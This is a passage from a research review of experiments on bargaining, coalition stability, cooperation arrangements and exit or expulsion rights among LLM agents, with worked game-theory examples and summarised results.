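As a buyer, o3 also got weaker sellers to break their limits. When no deal could benefit both sides, GPT-4.1 sold to o3 at a loss in 11.5% of cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 9.5%. GPT-4.1's average across all five buyers was only 2.3%. When o3 was also the seller, it never sold to o3 at a loss. An agent's reliability in protecting its fallback therefore depends on its opponent, and testing it against mild opponents will overstate that reliability.

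### Whether an unused option changes the price

None of these studies varies outside options in a way that could distinguish split-the-difference from the outside option principle, and no published experiment with AI agents appears to do so.

Several of these experiments vary the lowest price a seller will take, which is easy to mistake for varying the seller's outside option. Suppose a buyer would pay up to 100, and two sellers refuse anything below 40. The first would have to spend 40 to make the item. The second already has the item, has no use for it and holds an offer of 40 from somebody else. Split-the-difference predicts a price of 70 in both cases. The outside option principle also predicts 70 for the first seller, since the surplus is 60 and two equally patient players halve it. For the second seller it predicts 50, because the rival offer of 40 is less than the 50 the seller would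 get without it. Only the second seller has an outside option worth anything, so an experiment has to vary that kind of offer to tell the theories apart.

Bergemann and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues, and Liang and Xu all set the payoff from leaving to zero. Liang and Xu did so to keep credible exit threats out of their results. Bin Tareaf gave the fallback a numerical value, but the test used fixed offers, so there was no bargaining over the division. Shah and colleagues varied the strength of alternatives only in words, combined this variation with time pressure, and left the price limits unchanged.

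PieArena gives agents numerical fallbacks (BATNAs), but Zhu and colleagues compare models and do not vary the fallbacks within a scenario. Agents that have not agreed after six rounds receive their fallbacks automatically. As in the timed experiments by Anbarci and Feltovich, this deadline would make even a clear effect of the fallbacks on the price hard to interpret.

In a suitable and inexpensive experiment, two agents, A and B, could divide 100 points by alternating offers, with a penalty for delay and no fixed last round. The researchers would set A's outside option to 0, 30 or 60. If A can get the option only by quitting after an offer from B, only split-the-difference predicts that raising it from 0 to 30 will increase A's share. In a second version, A would receive the same payoff only if a random event ended the talks. Agents that understood how the versions differ would respond to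 the option of 30 only in the second.

There is some reason to expect capable agents to follow the outside option principle. Opus and Sol acted as if an empty threat to refuse did not matter, and the same reasoning would lead B to ignore an option of 30. In Liang and Xu's study, the discount factors stated in the prompts accounted for 90% of the variation in shares that the design produced, so the agents also responded to losses from delay, on which the principle depends. But the hold-up game ends after a few moves, so an agent can solve it by reasoning backwards from the last one, and bargaining without a last round is harder. Language models have also been trained on much advice that treats every good alternative as leverage, and an agent that followed this advice would ask for more because of an option it would never take.

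## Groups of AI agents whose members can leave

When two agents gain by working together, they can always divide the gain so that neither would do better alone. A group of three or more may have no division that gives every member a reason to stay, because some members can leave together and work without the rest.

### When no division holds a group together

Suppose three agents, A, B and C, earn 120 together. Any two of them could leave with their own equipment and earn 90, while an agent alone earns nothing. If the three split the 120 equally, each gets 40, so A and B could leave and get 45 each. C, left with nothing, could then offer A 50 to change partners and keep 40. B could respond by offering C 45, and so on.

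No split of the 120 would keep every pair from leaving. A pair will stay only if its two members together get at least 90, so the totals for the three pairs must add up to at least 270. Each agent belongs to two pairs, so this sum counts every share twice. The shares themselves must therefore add up to at least 135, which is more than the 120 the group has.

In game theory, a division of a group's earnings is in the "core" if no subgroup could do better by leaving. Eslami (2026), in *Dynamic Coalition Formation and Communication Pricing in Skill-Based Agentic AI Systems*, gives the standard definition, which requires the division to hand out exactly what the whole group earns and to give every subgroup at least as much in total as it could earn by itself. In the example the core is empty, even though the three members earn 30 more together than they would if the group split.

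If a pair could earn only 80, a stable division would need shares that add up to at least 120. The group has exactly 120, so 40 each would be the only stable division. If a pair could earn 60, any division that gave nobody more than 60 would be stable.

An exit cost can have the same effect. If a departing pair had to leave behind equipment worth 10, leaving would bring the pair 80, the same as its share of an equal split, so the equal split would hold. If leavers forfeited everything, the group could also give A the whole 120, because B and C would gain nothing by leaving. An exit cost can therefore be large enough to keep a group together but much too small to trap its members.

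A group with an empty core may still stay together, because the core does not account for what happens after a subgroup leaves. A might foresee that C would then try to lure B away, and so prefer a steady 40 to a risky 45.

Under a different test, a set of groups is Nash-stable if no agent would rather move by itself to another group or work alone. If every group has to split its earnings equally, the group of three is Nash-stable, because an agent that left by itself would fall from 40 to nothing. But two of its members would gain by leaving together.

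If A and B have already left, the result is not Nash-stable, because C would rather join them for 40 than stay alone. The definition of Nash stability lets C join without permission. A and B would refuse if they could, because C's arrival would cut each of their shares from 45 to 40.

Teams of AI agents often have overlapping skills, which makes an empty core more likely. The Shapley value, which Hart and Moore used to divide the returns from a yacht, is certain to be in the core if an agent always adds at least as much to a larger group as to a smaller one. Eslami assumes the opposite for teams of LLM agents, since a second verifier usually adds less than the first, and leaves open whether the core of such a team is empty. If a team with no members earns nothing, the core is empty whenever the agents' skills overlap at all. The agents could then earn more in total separately than as a team,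 so the team cannot pay every agent what it could earn alone.

If either of two identical coders could do a job worth 100 alone, each would demand 100 to stay in a team that earns 100. Only one of them could sell the job, so the problem is that the team has a member it doesn't need. In Eslami's simulation, a program that added agents only when they were worth their cost chose about two of eight candidates on average. Using all eight achieved 38.8% of the best possible result.

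### Letting agents choose their group

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) tested whether LLM agents settle into Nash-stable groups in *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*. Six agents, two each running on GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3, formed groups to answer a question that called for mathematics, factual knowledge or logic. In each round, the agents saw the current groups and considered whether to move, and one agent could switch. An episode ended when no agent wanted to move, or after 30 rounds.

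The researchers ran 400 episodes under each of six conditions. In the condition they designed, Coalition-of-Thought, they prompted each agent to compare the members' abilities, look for gaps and overlaps, estimate each group's performance and coordination costs, and then state a preference.

| How agents chose their groups | Episodes ending in Nash stability |
|---|---|
| Random assignment | 28.3% |
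| A direct question about their preference | 41.8% |
| Joining whichever group paid most at once | 52.1% |
| General step-by-step reasoning | 58.4% |
| Several rounds of reasoning and a majority vote | 62.7% |
| Coalition-of-Thought | 73.2% |

With Coalition-of-Thought, stability fell from 82.3% for four agents to 57.2% for ten.

Guo and colleagues measured these stability rates by asking each agent whether it would prefer another group, not by comparing payoffs. Their payoff formula subtracts a coordination cost that rises steeply with group size, so every agent would get between 0.51 and 0.57 alone but at most 0.19 in a pair, and less in a larger group. Agents that followed the formula would all work alone, but these agents formed groups of about two on average. The 73.2% is therefore how often agents consistently said they would stay, not how often they would have lost by leaving.

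The formula may undervalue working together, since agents using Coalition-of-Thought answered 81% of questions correctly, compared with 72% for agents given only a direct question.

The mathematical guarantees also hold only under restrictive conditions. Guo and colleagues prove that a stable grouping exists if any move that benefits the mover also raises the total value of all the groups, and if a more capable agent never adds less to a group than a less capable one. The proof also requires that payoffs from different groups be equal or differ by some minimum gap, and that the agents' errors be smaller than half that gap. The last condition failed in the experiment, where the gap was about 0.08 but the agents became unreliable when payoffs differed by less than 0.14 to 0.22.

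Another theorem gives a minimum probability of stability without requiring such small errors. It assumes that the agents decide independently of one another. The researchers calculate a minimum of 35%, but they use a 90% success rate estimated from the experiment itself. With the 38% success rate that their theory guarantees, the minimum is about 15%.

Only one agent could move at a time, and no group could turn it away, so the experiment could not show whether two agents would desert a third, as in the example of A, B and C.

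### Declining an arrangement

An agent can also refuse an arrangement before it begins. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of sustaining cooperation, two of which agents could decline. They told six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, to maximise their own points in the prisoner's dilemma and three similar games.

The two arrangements that agents could decline were a mediator, which is a program that chooses an agent's move if the agent lets it, and a contract, which requires payments between players based on what they do. The agents proposed the mediators and contracts themselves and voted on which to use. In the table, 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulation in which the more successful models gradually replace the others.

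| Arrangement | Could agents decline it? | Average payoff | Payoff after less successful models decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repeated play with one partner | No | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Changing partners with visible records | No | 0.23 to 0.32 | Not calculated |
| Mediator | Yes | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | Yes | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The arrangements that agents could refuse worked best. A well-designed mediator gives an agent nothing to gain by refusing. In the study's prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. Suppose the mediator cooperates if both players use it and defects if only one does. If one player uses it, the other gets 2 by also using it and at most 1 by declining.

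A larger group needs the same safeguard. In the three-player game, everyone gets 1.5 if all cooperate, but a lone defector gets 2 and the other two get 1. If one player declined and the mediator went on cooperating for the others, that player would gain by staying out. The mediator has to defect for the remaining two, which leaves them no worse off here because they would get 1 either way.

An agent that declines a mediator still plays the game, so others can exploit it, unlike an agent that exits Song and Han's optional prisoner's dilemma. Tewolde and colleagues did not test a version in which the mediator or contract was compulsory, so their results do not show whether the freedom to decline helped. It may have hurt at first, because GPT-4o and the small model Qwen3-30B often failed to use the mediator. The researchers say this is why contracts initially did better.

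The poor result for visible records also matters for exit rights because, in theory, a right to leave does the least harm when a cheat's next partner can see its record. But these models cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record. Records might work better if agents could use them to avoid cheats, which they could not do here because the researchers assigned partners at random.

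### Moving to another group

In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), seven copies of a model played a 15-round game in which they could switch between two groups every round. Each copy received 20 tokens a round and decided how many to put into its group's common pool. The pool grew by 60%, and the members shared it equally. In one of the groups, members could also pay to reward or punish one another. The game was based on an experiment that Özgür Gürerk and co-authors ran with people.

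| Players | Choices of the group with sanctions | Average contribution out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 93% by the final rounds | 18.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.6% | 18.7 |
| GPT-4o | 97.5% | 13.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 58.9% | 14.9 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 100% | 11.1 |
| o1-mini | 28.0% | 5.4 |

Models that chose the group with sanctions did not always contribute much. All the o3-mini agents at the medium setting joined it, but they kept contributing about half their tokens. GPT-4o mini chose that group much less often but contributed more. Every model rewarded more often than it punished, whereas people did the opposite.

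Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that models trained to reason cooperate less. In the later CoopEval experiments, newer models without reasoning also defected when no arrangement supported cooperation. Unlike CoopEval, the earlier 2025 study did not tell agents to maximise their points.

Splitting up wastes unusually little in this game. If everyone contributes fully, each member gets 32 from the pool whether the group has two members or seven. Cooperators could therefore leave free riders behind without losing anything, but they could not stop the free riders from following. In the example of A, B and C, by contrast, a departure wastes at least 30.

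*Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026) comes closer to testing a right to leave with one's own assets. Agents in arbitrarily named groups divided points among one another for ten rounds. In one experiment, Chen then added five scripted rounds in which two members of an agent's own group mistreated it and the others went along with them. The agent could give up 3 of its 10 points to change groups. On 14 of 15 models, 92% to 100% of agents did. On 13 of the models, no agents changed groups after five uneventful rounds.

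When the mistreatment came from another group, many agents also paid to leave, usually to join a neutral third group. None of the agents running on GPT-4.1 or GPT-6 Astra had said they would leave in that situation, but all of them paid to do so. This is a reason to be cautious about measures of stability that rely on what agents say, such as that of Guo and colleagues.

Agents rarely moved just to join a richer group. In another experiment, Chen gave three groups very different amounts of wealth and offered each agent a free move to another group, with its wealth kept. Agents on eight of the 15 models never accepted, and those on six others accepted at most 10% of the time. When the richest other group invited them, 93% of GPT-4o agents accepted, but at most 3% did on several stronger models.

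This reluctance does not show that the agents ignored a good outside option, because a newcomer got no share of the rich group's wealth, and rich agents favoured their own group much less than poor agents did. Agents running on 11 of the models gave an established member about nine points and a newcomer about one. An agent that moved would have lost its standing, even though it would have kept its assets and nobody punished deserters.

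### Being expelled

A group can also expel a member. In the example, A and B each gain 5 by separating from C, whether they leave or expel it. C's right to leave does not protect it from expulsion.

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) studied expulsion in a simulated fishery. Five agents each needed seven units of fish a round, and any that ran out of fish and savings dropped out permanently. The agents could write laws as short computer programs and pass them by majority vote. In the harshest version, the lake's sustainable catch fell to 28 units, enough for four agents but not five.

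When fish were plentiful, the power to make laws raised the share of communities that survived without starvation from 52.5% to 75%, though the difference was not statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests. In the harshest version, the share rose only from zero to 2.5%. Across all versions, 17% of proposed bills would have expelled an identified member, but only 1.6% of those bills passed. In the harshest version, even members whom such a bill would have spared voted for it only 18% of the time. The remaining agents could gain by forming a smaller group, as A and B can, but most did not vote for it.

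Rehm put variants of one expulsion law to agents in separate test votes. The agents approved it 8% of the time when a preview named the agent that would be expelled immediately, and 55% of the time when the expulsion would happen later and the preview named nobody. Most voters in the second case mentioned the expulsion when they explained their vote, so they had not overlooked it.

Agents also voted on their own removal. When fish were too scarce for everyone, 34% approved it. Adding a sentence about duty to the community raised approval to 91%, and adding one about self-interest lowered it to 2.5%. The agents were consenting to expulsion rather than exercising a right to leave, because they could not leave without a majority and had nowhere to earn anything afterwards.

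A common reserve of 100 units made expulsion largely unnecessary. In the harshest version, it raised the share of communities that survived without starvation from 2.5% to 27.5%, and most of those communities kept all five members. Letting agents reason at length produced the same rate, but all of those communities survived by removing members.

### Claims about exit rights that remain untested

None of these experiments let several agents leave together, take their own resources and earn a known amount without the others, so it is unknown whether LLM agents would break up a group with an empty core. Researchers could test this with the example of A, B and C by raising a pair's potential earnings from 60 to 100. If agents respond to the threat of a pair leaving, equal splits should become less stable once a pair can earn more than 80. Charging a departing pair 20 should then raise that threshold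 to 100.

There is also no good evidence that a right to leave makes the other members of a group of AI agents behave better. In Chen's experiment, mistreated agents left, but a script controlled the members who mistreated them, so the risk of losing a member could not change their behavior. A proper test would have the same models work together repeatedly, with and without the right to leave. In *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, Tonini and Galke (2025) let agents end a match early and move on to another opponent, but they did so in every condition.

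The effect of forfeiture is equally uncertain. Chen charged agents for leaving in one experiment and let them leave for free in another, but their reasons for leaving also differed between the two. To measure the effect, researchers would have to vary only what a leaver keeps, and record how many agents leave and how the group treats those that stay.
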